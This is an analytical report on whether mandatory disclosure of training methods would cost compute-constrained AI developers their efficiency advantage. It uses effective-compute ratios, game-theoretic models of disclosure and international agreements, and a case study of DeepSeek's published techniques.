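# Algorithmic efficiency as a secret of trailing AI developers, and what disclosure would cost them

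## Compute, algorithmic efficiency and the argument about disclosure

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on a stretch of text, compares the predicted next word with the actual one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its admittedly speculative guess for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 nearly matched on some tests, is ten times as high.

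More compute generally produces a better model because it allows more parameters, more training text and more practice on problems with checkable answers. The returns diminish steeply. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute behind the last one, as *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out, so analysts usually compare developers by ratios ("ten times as much") rather than differences. Final training runs use only part of the compute that AI companies buy. Most of it goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI. A company short of chips therefore tests fewer ideas, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers.

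Capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute through its methods, data and engineering. Heim and Pilz give an example from image recognition in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Cheaper hardware explains some of the fall, since the computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Better algorithms explain more of it. Between 2012 and 2022, they halved the number of operations needed for that accuracy every nine months. Over four years, hardware accounts for a factor of four and algorithms for a factor of about forty, which together come close to the two-hundredfold drop in price.

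Estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves for language models differ widely. In the comments on the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant thought the post's estimate was too high, but that a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability was too low. The pace matters here because methods that become outdated quickly are worth less as secrets.

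### Effective compute

To compare developers whose methods differ, one can multiply each developer's physical compute by an efficiency factor. The product is its effective compute.

Suppose a leader trains a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a trailing developer trains one with 10²⁵, a sixteenth as much. The trailing developer has found methods that make each of its operations worth four of the leader's, so its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ and the gap shrinks from sixteenfold to fourfold. If the leader then learns these methods, and they work equally well at its scale, its effective compute rises to 6.4 × 10²⁶ and the gap is sixteenfold again. The trailing developer's model is no worse than before, but the developer has lost the efficiency advantage that partly offset its shortage of chips.

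The loss is smaller if the leader had already found some of the methods on its own. If it had reached a factor of two, the gap would have been eight before the disclosure, and disclosure could at most have doubled it. An obligation to disclose puts at risk only the undisclosed efficiency factor, which is the part of a developer's efficiency advantage that its rival does not yet have.

A single figure for algorithmic efficiency is a simplification, because gains can vary with the task and the scale of the model. DeepSeek used R1 to improve smaller models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI found that the apparent saving in compute was several-fold on a test of science questions but several orders of magnitude on a test of mathematics. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, over older designs grows with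 the compute used, so a factor measured in a small model may be wrong for a large one.

### The gap in chips and the gap in capability

The developers with the most compute and those with the most capable models are currently both American, so "leader" means the same companies whether developers are ranked by compute or by capability. The trailing developers in most of the literature are Chinese. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The gap was even wider for OpenAI. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has estimated that the top American companies have roughly sixteen times the AI compute of the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

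80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the same sixteenfold figure to compare the United States with China as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, a law and policy journal. According to that analysis, about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute is in the United States and 14 percent is in China, a ratio of a little over five. The difference may be due to dates, but more probably the sixteenfold figure compares leading companies and the fivefold figure compares countries. An argument about developers should use the sixteenfold figure.

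The shortage has two main causes, which Kyle Chan named in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026: American export controls on advanced chips and the limited capital of Chinese companies, especially start-ups. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot replace advanced chips and memory, which remain the binding constraint.

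Chinese AI developers appear to trail American ones by much less in capability than in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) drew this distinction early, forecasting that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year while the United States kept its advantage in total compute. The prediction about compute has held up better than the one about capability. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

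Estimates from the autumn of 2026 mostly stay near that average. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, from October, gives three to six. ChinaTalk gives six to seven, but its author would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house before release. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months. A government test of one model is consistent with these estimates. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, although Zhipu placed its model's coding ability between two much newer Anthropic models.

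By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article of 9 October in a Chinese state newspaper, reports a gap of "around 3 percent, the lowest on record". *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a similar Stanford figure from earlier in the year, a lead of 2.7 percent for Anthropic's top model over DeepSeek's. These figures contradict the estimates above less than they seem to, because a percentage depends on where a scale puts its zero, and a few percent can stand for months of work. Recent models score around 150 on Epoch AI's scale, and the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. On such a scale, 3 percent would be 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress.

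Even converting a gap in scores into months gives only a rough figure. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The average gap in scores was eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so counting back to the last comparable release can give a different answer from dividing the gap by the average yearly gain.

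The choice of index matters at least as much. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examines Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that is weighted towards agents and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a score that the analyst computed by Epoch's method. Both figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the trailing model's current level. The analyst also projects trend lines forward, and these have Chinese models reaching the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eleven months after its release in April 2026. Six or seven months is a fair working figure for the lag in late 2026, but it refers to released models and general capability.

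### What closes the distance

The Institute for Progress used the past relation between compute and capability to estimate the lead expected from America's sixteenfold compute advantage. The result was about 13 months, roughly double the observed lead. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, as such estimates assume, half the expected lead corresponds to only a fourfold advantage. Something would then be giving Chinese developers the equivalent of about four times the chips they have.

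Secret efficiency methods are one possible explanation for the difference, and the argument about disclosure depends on them. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation from American models recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which would explain the entire difference without better methods. But ChinaTalk calls the evidence for that estimate scarce, and distillation is not the only borrowed advantage. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates home-grown capability (domestic chips, talent and data) from capability derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage as well as distillation. A developer's algorithmic efficiency therefore can't be inferred from its ranking alone.

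Still, some developers that trail in chips lead in particular methods. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a newsletter essay otherwise critical of Chinese imitation, credits Chinese companies with leading the world in research on model efficiency. Its example is DeepSeek's technique for reducing the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said that Chinese methods had cut the complexity of those calculations by an order of magnitude, and attributed this to necessity. His figure covers only attention, so the saving on a whole training run will be smaller.

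Epoch AI accepts that scarcity pushes a developer towards risky ideas that save compute, and that a company with giant training runs has more to lose if such an idea fails. But it doubts that companies with little compute innovate faster overall, because testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, the richest companies can pay for the best researchers, and the largest advances (modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws, reasoning models) came from OpenAI and Google. A developer can lead in some methods while trailing in most, and a trailing developer fears disclosure because of the overall balance across methods.

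### The argument and its premises

The worry about disclosure can now take a more exact form. An agreement or law obliges all developers to reveal something about their models and training, anything from compute totals to working code. The trailing developer objects that it would lose more than the leader. Its objection rests on four premises:

1. The trailing developer relies more than the leader on methods that it has not disclosed.
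2. The leader does not already have these methods.
3. Disclosure would transfer them in a form that the leader can use.
4. The leader would gain more from them than the trailing developer gets back from the leader's own disclosures.

All four can be checked against evidence. A developer that has already published its methods has little to lose by revealing them, and 80,000 Hours notes that most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models for anyone to download. However, a model's parameters do not show everything about how it was produced, so a developer that releases them can still keep some secrets about data and training.

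The leader may already have trailing developers' methods, depending on how well knowledge spreads when no one is required to disclose it. Epoch AI observes that leading and trailing developers copy each other. Large companies read the academic literature, researchers change employers, and open models are easy to study. A leader with many researchers may also discover the same methods independently. In each of these cases, the efficiency advantage that trailing developers keep secret shrinks before any disclosure agreement takes effect.

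A rival with access to disclosed information may not be able to use it. It can learn very little about method from a list of chips and operating hours, but may learn a great deal from training code. Even a method it fully understands brings no benefit until a model uses it. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, on top of the time needed to work out which ideas succeed. This adoption lag lets the trailing developer keep its advantage for a while after disclosure, possibly for much of the methods' useful life if they go out of date quickly.

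The balance between the two sides is the hardest premise to judge, because a rule that applied to everyone would make both sides share their methods. If the leader holds more undisclosed methods, as Epoch AI's account of who invented what suggests, general disclosure would narrow the gap in effective compute. If both sides end up with the same methods, and those methods work equally well at every scale, Epoch AI's rule applies: "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". The trailing developer is then worse off only if it was more efficient than the leader before disclosure. This would not hold for methods that work better at larger scale, because they would help the side with more chips more.

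The plainest loss to a trailing developer is in relative position, measured as a ratio of effective compute or as months of lag. A developer can lose position while its models improve, for example when it learns from the leader but the leader learns more from it. Heim and Pilz point out that where AI systems compete directly, as in chess or perhaps in trading and law, even a small difference in performance can bring disproportionate rewards. In such a market, better models may not make up for a developer's loss of position.

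Disclosure could also cost a developer revenue. Chinese models appeal to customers largely because of their price. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that in the business workflows it tracks, they handle around 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. If efficient methods make that price possible, a rival that acquires them can cut its own prices. The sums at risk are modest by the leaders' standards. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and CAISI puts Zhipu's revenue for 2025 at $105 million. Still, losing a price advantage could put a company of Zhipu's size out of business.

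The last thing disclosure could take away is bargaining strength, which concerns governments more than companies. A government can trade a method that the other side wants, but not if a rule requires it to disclose the method at the outset. Qian describes a fear in Washington that China may have "a secret advantage in AI" that benchmarks fail to capture, and argues that such fears affect American decisions about slowing down more than measured lags do. Disclosure would give away such an advantage if it exists. But even a government whose developers had no secret would lose influence if that influence rested partly on uncertainty, because disclosure would show that there was no hidden advantage.

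## Theory: who gains when an efficiency method is shared

A trailing developer that objects to disclosure fears for its position relative to the leader, so this section tracks the ratio of their effective compute. The arithmetic below is original to this report and uses only the definition of effective compute.

### The ratio of effective compute

Call the leader's physical compute C₁ and the trailing developer's C₂, and call their undisclosed efficiency factors a₁ and a₂. Methods that both sides already use multiply both products equally and cancel, so the leader's advantage in effective compute is

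(C₁/C₂) × (a₁/a₂).

If only the trailing developer discloses, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of a₂ and the ratio becomes (C₁/C₂) × a₁. If only the leader discloses, the trailing developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a₁ and the ratio becomes (C₁/C₂) ÷ a₂. If both disclose, they have the same methods and differ only in chips, so the ratio is C₁/C₂.

Suppose the leader has ten times the trailing developer's compute, and secret methods make the leader's compute twice as effective and the trailing developer's four times as effective. The leader then starts with a fivefold advantage in effective compute. The table shows this case and the same case with the two efficiency factors swapped.

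| Who discloses | Ratio if the trailing side has better secrets (a₁ = 2, a₂ = 4) | Ratio if the leader has better secrets (a₁ = 4, a₂ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 20 |
| Trailing developer only | 20 | 40 |
| Leader only | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If the trailing developer has the better secrets, disclosing them raises the ratio from 5 to 20, and the trailing developer loses its factor of four. The leader's disclosure lowers the ratio from 5 to 2.5, and the leader loses its factor of two. A developer that discloses loses exactly its own factor, regardless of the gap in chips or what the other developer does. Mutual disclosure multiplies the ratio by a₂/a₁, so it hurts the trailing developer only if a₂ is larger than a₁. If the factors are swapped, mutual disclosure halves the leader's advantage, from 20 to 10.

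A developer with far fewer chips than the leader can therefore still improve its position under a disclosure rule that binds everyone. If a government rejects such a rule because its developers would fall further behind, it is in effect claiming that their secrets are worth more than the leader's.

The ratios can be converted roughly into months of lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, each doubling is worth a little over three months. In the table's first case, the trailing developer starts about seven and a half months behind. It falls to eleven months behind if both developers disclose, and to fourteen if only it does.

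Both sides gain in absolute terms from mutual disclosure, because each receives the other's efficiency factor. Set the trailing developer's physical compute at 1. Before disclosure, the leader has 20 units of effective compute and the trailing developer has 4. Afterwards they have 80 and 8. The gap grows from 16 units to 72, which probably explains why a leader using borrowed methods "at larger scale" sounds alarming. But the ratio between them, which matters more for capability, only doubles, from 5 to 10. The absolute gap would grow from 38 units to 72 even if the leader had the better secrets.

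One side's gain in the ratio is the other's loss, so no exchange of methods can improve both sides' positions. If each side cared only about its position, neither would disclose anything voluntarily. The side with the better secrets would also reject a rule requiring both to disclose, unless the agreement gave it something else.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The two sides' methods may overlap. Suppose the trailing developer's methods are worth a factor of four in total, but the leader has independently found some of them, worth a factor of two. Then a₂ is 2, the same as a₁, and the ratio is 10 both before and after mutual disclosure. The trailing developer loses nothing, though it may believe it is giving away a fourfold advantage. It has no good way to check beforehand, since the leader keeps its methods secret too. Likewise, a trailing developer that has already worked out most of what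 the leader knows will get little in return for its own secrets.

A method can be worth more to the leader than to its inventor if its gain grows with scale. If the gain is proportional to C^0.1, where C is compute, it is 10^0.1, or 1.26, times larger at ten times the compute. The trailing developer's factor of four then becomes a factor of five for the leader, and if only the trailing developer discloses, the ratio rises from 5 to 25 instead of 20. If the leader's methods depend on scale in the same way, the leader's factor of two is worth only about 1.6 to the trailing developer. Mutual disclosure then leaves a ratio of almost 16, which is more than the tenfold ratio in chips.

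With both sides' methods scaling this way, the trailing developer gains from mutual disclosure only if the leader's factor is at least 1.6 times its own, each measured at its owner's scale, so equal secrets are no longer enough. The trailing developer still gains in the swapped case, where its disadvantage falls from 20 to 16. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements suggesting that much past algorithmic progress grew with scale, so the correction matters in practice. However, some methods should work the other way. For example, a technique for getting around slow connections between restricted chips is worth little to a company that can buy fast connections.

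Multiplying the factors also assumes that the methods' gains are independent, which they often will not be, because two methods may remove the same waste. If the leader's factor of two and the trailing developer's factor of four combine to five instead of eight, the ratio rises to 12.5 when only the trailing developer discloses and falls to 4 when only the leader does. Mutual disclosure still gives 10, because both sides then have the same combination. Overlap therefore reduces what a developer loses by disclosing first. Methods that reinforce each other increase that loss. With a combined factor of twelve, disclosure by the trailing developer alone raises the ratio to 30, which is a strong reason to insist that both sides disclose at the same time.

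Some methods would help rivals little even if disclosed in full. Fogelson and colleagues mention innovations that fit only one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software.

A trailing developer that discloses a secret method keeps its advantage until the leader can adopt the method. Suppose the method will be obsolete in twelve months and the leader needs five months to test it and train a model with it. The trailing developer then loses the last seven months of its advantage. The loss is smaller if the leader would have discovered the method by itself within those twelve months. If the method becomes obsolete before the leader can adopt it, the trailing developer loses nothing by disclosing it.

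Unequal adoption lags can temporarily hurt the trailing developer even under a fair rule. In the first case in the table, if the leader adopts the new methods after three months and the trailing developer after six, the ratio is 20 for the three months in between, as if only the trailing developer had disclosed, and then settles at 10. With the same lags in the swapped case, the ratio would first rise from 20 to 40, even though mutual disclosure eventually favours the trailing developer. Which side adopts faster is uncertain, since the leader has more compute for experiments but more to lose from a failed training run.

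### Thresholds, ceilings and other developers

Relative position matters less where a model only has to be good enough for some purpose. Mutual disclosure can then help or hurt the trailing developer, depending on how much effective compute that purpose requires. In the earlier example, disclosure moves the trailing developer from 4 units of effective compute to 8 and the leader from 20 to 80. If a commercially or militarily important capability requires 6 units, the trailing developer gains it, and the leader already had it. If it requires 50, only the leader gains it.

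*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, including for those who already invest the most. In the extended version, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write the relation as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance p. A new training method raises f_a, which moves the curve of performance against investment both left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect).

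They illustrate this with three kinds of developer, which spend a great deal, a moderate amount and very little. The big spender is the first to reach some "Capability X". As methods improve, the moderate spender reaches it and eventually an individual can too, but by then the big spender's models are much better.

For simplicity, the example assumes that investment stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Equal access amounts to complete mutual disclosure. The leader's lasting advantage in this model therefore corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the two sides differ only in compute.

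According to Pilz and colleagues, leaders keep that advantage as long as better performance remains valuable. They profit especially when a small improvement makes a new application possible, since for a while nobody else can offer it. They lose the advantage when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute can no longer improve them much. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that only needs to understand a fixed set of commands and does not benefit from recognising rare words. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect.

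Even at a ceiling, leaders may keep their customers by building models into products people already use, or by turning early profits into economies of scale. A trailing developer should care about the ratio in markets such as trading or litigation, where a slight advantage can win most of the reward. If it sells a device with fixed commands, it should care mainly about its own costs.

In the extended version, Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption of equal access. Large investors attract top researchers and often find improvements first, which they have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. This gives reason to expect that a₁ is larger than a₂, in which case mutual disclosure would benefit the trailing side. The evidence is indirect, because a company can be secretive about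 methods that others have already discovered. Pilz and colleagues also note that this secrecy makes it hard to estimate how efficient such companies are.

Fogelson and colleagues formalize the idea of a ceiling by comparing a developer that spends a fixed amount on training with one whose spending grows exponentially, while both benefit from the same progress in hardware and algorithms. On any measure of performance with an upper limit, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without an upper limit, assuming reasonably regular growth, the gap shrinks to zero only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The double logarithm is the threshold because the logarithms of the two compute budgets approach a fixed ratio, and taking the logarithm again turns a fixed ratio into a fixed difference.

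The answer can depend on the choice of measure, even when the underlying skill is the same. In one of their examples, a software engineer checks an AI coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to make no mistakes in that time, so her measure cannot exceed 100 percent. A second engineer wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks at an acceptable error rate, and his measure has no obvious limit. As cheap models improve, the first engineer will have less and less reason to pay for the best one, while the second will still see a difference.

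How much an efficiency gain matters in practice also depends on how it is measured. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. By the same relation, a secret method equivalent to four times the training compute reduces errors by only about a fifth. Losing exclusive use of that method might hardly matter when a customer tolerates occasional mistakes, but it could matter a great deal when a customer awards a contract to whichever model scores highest.

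In this model, proprietary methods slow convergence but do not prevent it in the long run, provided that some progress continues to reach everyone. But the gap on a bounded measure usually widens before it narrows, and a trailing developer with limited money may not survive until it closes.

If disclosure is public, the access effect also benefits developers other than the leader, including competitors with no more chips than the inventor. A developer that has the same compute as its nearest domestic rival, but secret methods that make it four times as efficient, has a fourfold lead over that rival. It loses all of that lead through disclosure if the rival had no secrets to reveal in exchange. For a small company, losing its lead over such a rival may be a more immediate threat than the American leader. Disclosure to a government inspector, or to the leader alone, would not have this effect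 unless the information leaked.

### Why competitors reveal research

A developer concerned only with its position relative to competitors has no reason to disclose voluntarily, yet companies do reveal research. Economists have explained this with models of races for a product or a patent. Most of the reasons they give depend on the company getting something in return.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product, where the first to finish wins a fixed reward. Each can use an old technology or look for a new one that speeds up development. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and offer the rival a licence, or conceal the discovery.

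In Kim and Poggi's formulas, the licence fee can determine whether the inventor gains from sharing. As an illustration, suppose the reward is 100, development takes four years on average with the old technology and one year with the new, and each firm spends 10 a year. A firm that has the new technology to itself can expect a profit of 72, and its rival can expect 12. If both have it, each can expect 45. Sharing raises the total from 84 to 90 because the race ends sooner and costs less. The inventor can charge up to 33 for a licence, which would bring its profit to 78, a gain of 6. If it shares without a fee, its profit falls to 45, a loss of 27.

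A firm may still conceal the technology even when it could license it for a fee. Patenting reveals the discovery to its rival, which can then stop its own search and put all its effort into the old technology. The rival now expects to do better without a licence, so it will pay less for one. The firm's choice also depends on the prior-use defence, a rule that may let a company keep using an invention it made independently, even if another company has patented it. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal their discoveries when this defence is strong and the reward for winning is high. When each firm can already see the other's research progress, the first to discover the technology always patents it.

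Frontier AI fits the conditions for secrecy quite well. The stakes are high, and a developer that has found a training method independently can usually keep using it, as if it had a very strong prior-use defence. The conditions for sharing are a poor fit because patents and licences play little part in the transfer of training methods between American and Chinese competitors, and infringement inside a rival's data centre would be hard to prove. AI development also has no single endpoint at which one company takes all the gains. Compulsory disclosure would most resemble the version in which the inventor shares without a fee, though under reciprocal disclosure the inventor would receive other developers' methods in return.

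Firms can also disclose research to keep rivals from getting patents. *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) models an inventor whose disclosures lower a rival's research costs but also make the rival less likely to obtain a patent, because they add to the published knowledge against which a patent office judges new applications. Even a firm that is behind therefore has a motive to publish, since doing so may stop the leader from securing exclusive rights. An AI developer that publishes a training method gains much less this way, because the leader can use the method without a patent and so loses little if it can't get one.

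Leaders have a different motive for disclosure. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leading firm that announces a pending patent to influence its follower's behavior in the product market and in research. The announcement signals strength. An AI company could send a similar signal without giving up any of its undisclosed efficiency factor by publishing impressive test results and not explaining how it achieved them.

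The timing of a discovery can also matter. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which firms are unsure how research will turn out and may hide success in the first stage. In the model, knowledge can pass between firms only if one of them completes that stage soon after the start. Applied to AI, this would suggest that developers share voluntarily only in the early years of a technology. But the model has a definite first stage, whereas AI developers make a continuing series of improvements, many of which are useful before any larger goal is reached.

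### The value of not being seen

Disclosure may reveal how far a developer has got without revealing its methods. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, firms that are nearly even compete hard, and the others drop out if one pulls far enough ahead. But if firms observe each other's research only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Reports on training runs would remove that delay, so a trailing developer would lose the chance to surprise the leader even if it kept every method secret. This loss is not included in a₂.

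A delay can also help the leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing firms that can agree to advance at a safe pace g, where full speed is 1. A firm that secretly races at full speed gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival finds out, where L is the detection time. If the safe pace is half speed and detection takes six months, the cheater gains three months. Independent evaluators inside companies could shorten L. But a shorter L makes no difference if the risk of disaster is low enough that the firms would not keep to the safe pace however quickly they detected cheating, or high enough that they would keep to it with any delay.

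Both models fit monitoring AI better than transferring AI methods. The patent race model assumes a prize at the end, but a delay in observing a competitor is just as useful when the competition continues. The pacing model assumes that a cheater's lead lasts, which is less safe to assume for AI because the rival could later copy the cheater's methods and reduce the lead.

### Sharing as part of a bargain

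An agreement could compensate whoever loses from disclosure. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) examines a principal who wants an expert to teach a novice, though the expert knows the novice will become a competitor. Nobody can make binding promises about the future, so the three have to rely on continued dealings. In the best arrangement, the expert first teaches as much as possible for free, then continues in small steps. The principal verifies each step and immediately pays the expert for the competition it will cause. If the parties are somewhat impatient, the novice never learns everything.

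One real case is China's car industry, where foreign manufacturers passed technology to Chinese partners in joint ventures under a "quid pro quo" policy. In AI, a trailing developer with better methods would be the expert, and the leader with more chips would be the novice. Teaching in small steps would limit what the trailing developer could lose if the leader stopped cooperating. But the model requires a principal that can verify the teaching and pay for it. A government could do this for its own companies, while a treaty between two rival governments has no such principal.

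In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which a leader shares knowledge with a laggard. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, the two competitors develop technologies whose benefits are private but whose risks affect everyone. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they do not use it for weapons.

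The pact has to be self-enforcing, which favors sharing technology over paying money. A leader that promises payments can stop paying once the laggard is no longer a threat, whereas a laggard that has received technology can still resume racing if the leader breaks its word. The model does not require either side to monitor the other perfectly. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard far behind cannot credibly threaten to race, and one close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up.

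The order of disclosure in an AI agreement therefore matters. If the laggard first had to disclose superior methods, the gap might become too large for the leader to offer anything. The gap might instead become too small for the laggard to accept restraint if the leader disclosed first. The assumption that the technologies are separate is the hardest to apply to AI. A better method for training language models improves medical, commercial and military applications, so a leader would struggle to share useful discoveries without also helping the laggard build what it had agreed not to build.

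*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much a laggard can depend on borrowed knowledge. In its model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month. If the leader halts and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. Gan applies the model to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures hold only if about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

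By the same formula, if the leader were more open and δ doubled, the catch-up time would fall from twelve months to about eight. With no diffusion at all, it would rise to about thirty. These figures are scenario results and have not been measured. More importantly, diffusion in Gan's model runs only from the leader to the follower, which amounts to setting a₂ at 1. The follower then has no useful secrets and can only gain from a mutual rule. That may describe a developer that mostly imitates, but it excludes the case that worries trailing developers with methods of their own.

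Gan also models whether the countries would keep to a mutual pause. In his example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which they would share equally. The pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 10 percent and saves development costs, so it is worth 2.5 to each country, compared with 1.0 for a race. The model includes the cost of monitoring but not the harm that transparency can do to a country's security.

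To include that harm, suppose disclosure permanently moves a tenth of strategic control from the follower to the leader, leaving the follower with 40 percent instead of 50. The pause is then worth 2.14 to the follower, still more than twice the value of a race. But the follower has more to gain by cheating and less reason to pay for inspections. With Gan's other figures unchanged, the monitoring needed to deter the follower rises from 0.032 to 0.047 expected detections a month, while the most it would pay for falls from 0.056 to 0.042. No level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the agreement collapses. It would survive if the follower kept 45 percent of control. Gan stresses that no evidence supports the values for survival and control, so these percentages are only illustrative. Still, the calculation shows how a moderate loss of position could undo an agreement that would leave the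 trailing country better off.

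## Case study: DeepSeek's methods and what it published

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that made up for a shortage of chips with better methods, so it is a good case for checking how much of a trailing developer's efficiency is undisclosed. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, finances the Hangzhou company through his hedge fund. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, a month later.

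DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2022 American export rules. An H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 that Nvidia sold elsewhere, but it exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. DeepSeek also had few chips. Its methods reduce the operations or memory a model needs, or the time chips spend waiting for data.

### How the methods work

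A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides the largest part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent.

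Training compute grows with the number of parameters each token uses, so a dense model of V3's full size would have needed eighteen times as much compute. That figure overstates the saving, because the dense model would probably have performed better than V3. A fairer comparison is between V3's predecessor, V2, and DeepSeek's earlier dense model of 67 billion parameters. According to DeepSeek, V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train and performed better.

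The router can undo this saving by sending too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but this can make the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a correction that raises the router's score for an underused expert and lowers it for an overloaded one.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs when generating text. In the attention step, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information it passes on to them. Models ordinarily keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which can fill much of a chip's memory in a long conversation. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one short list of numbers per token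 and reconstructs the keys and values from it.

DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93.3 percent smaller than its dense predecessor's and that its maximum text-generation speed was 5.76 times as high, though other changes contributed to the speed. A smaller cache lets each chip serve more users, which a company with few chips needs even though export rules had not reduced the H800's memory.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, making V3 one of the first very large models trained this way. An H800 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take half the space and half the time to send. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so one very large number in a group can cause all the small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, added up intermediate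 results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25 percent of its value in 16-bit training.

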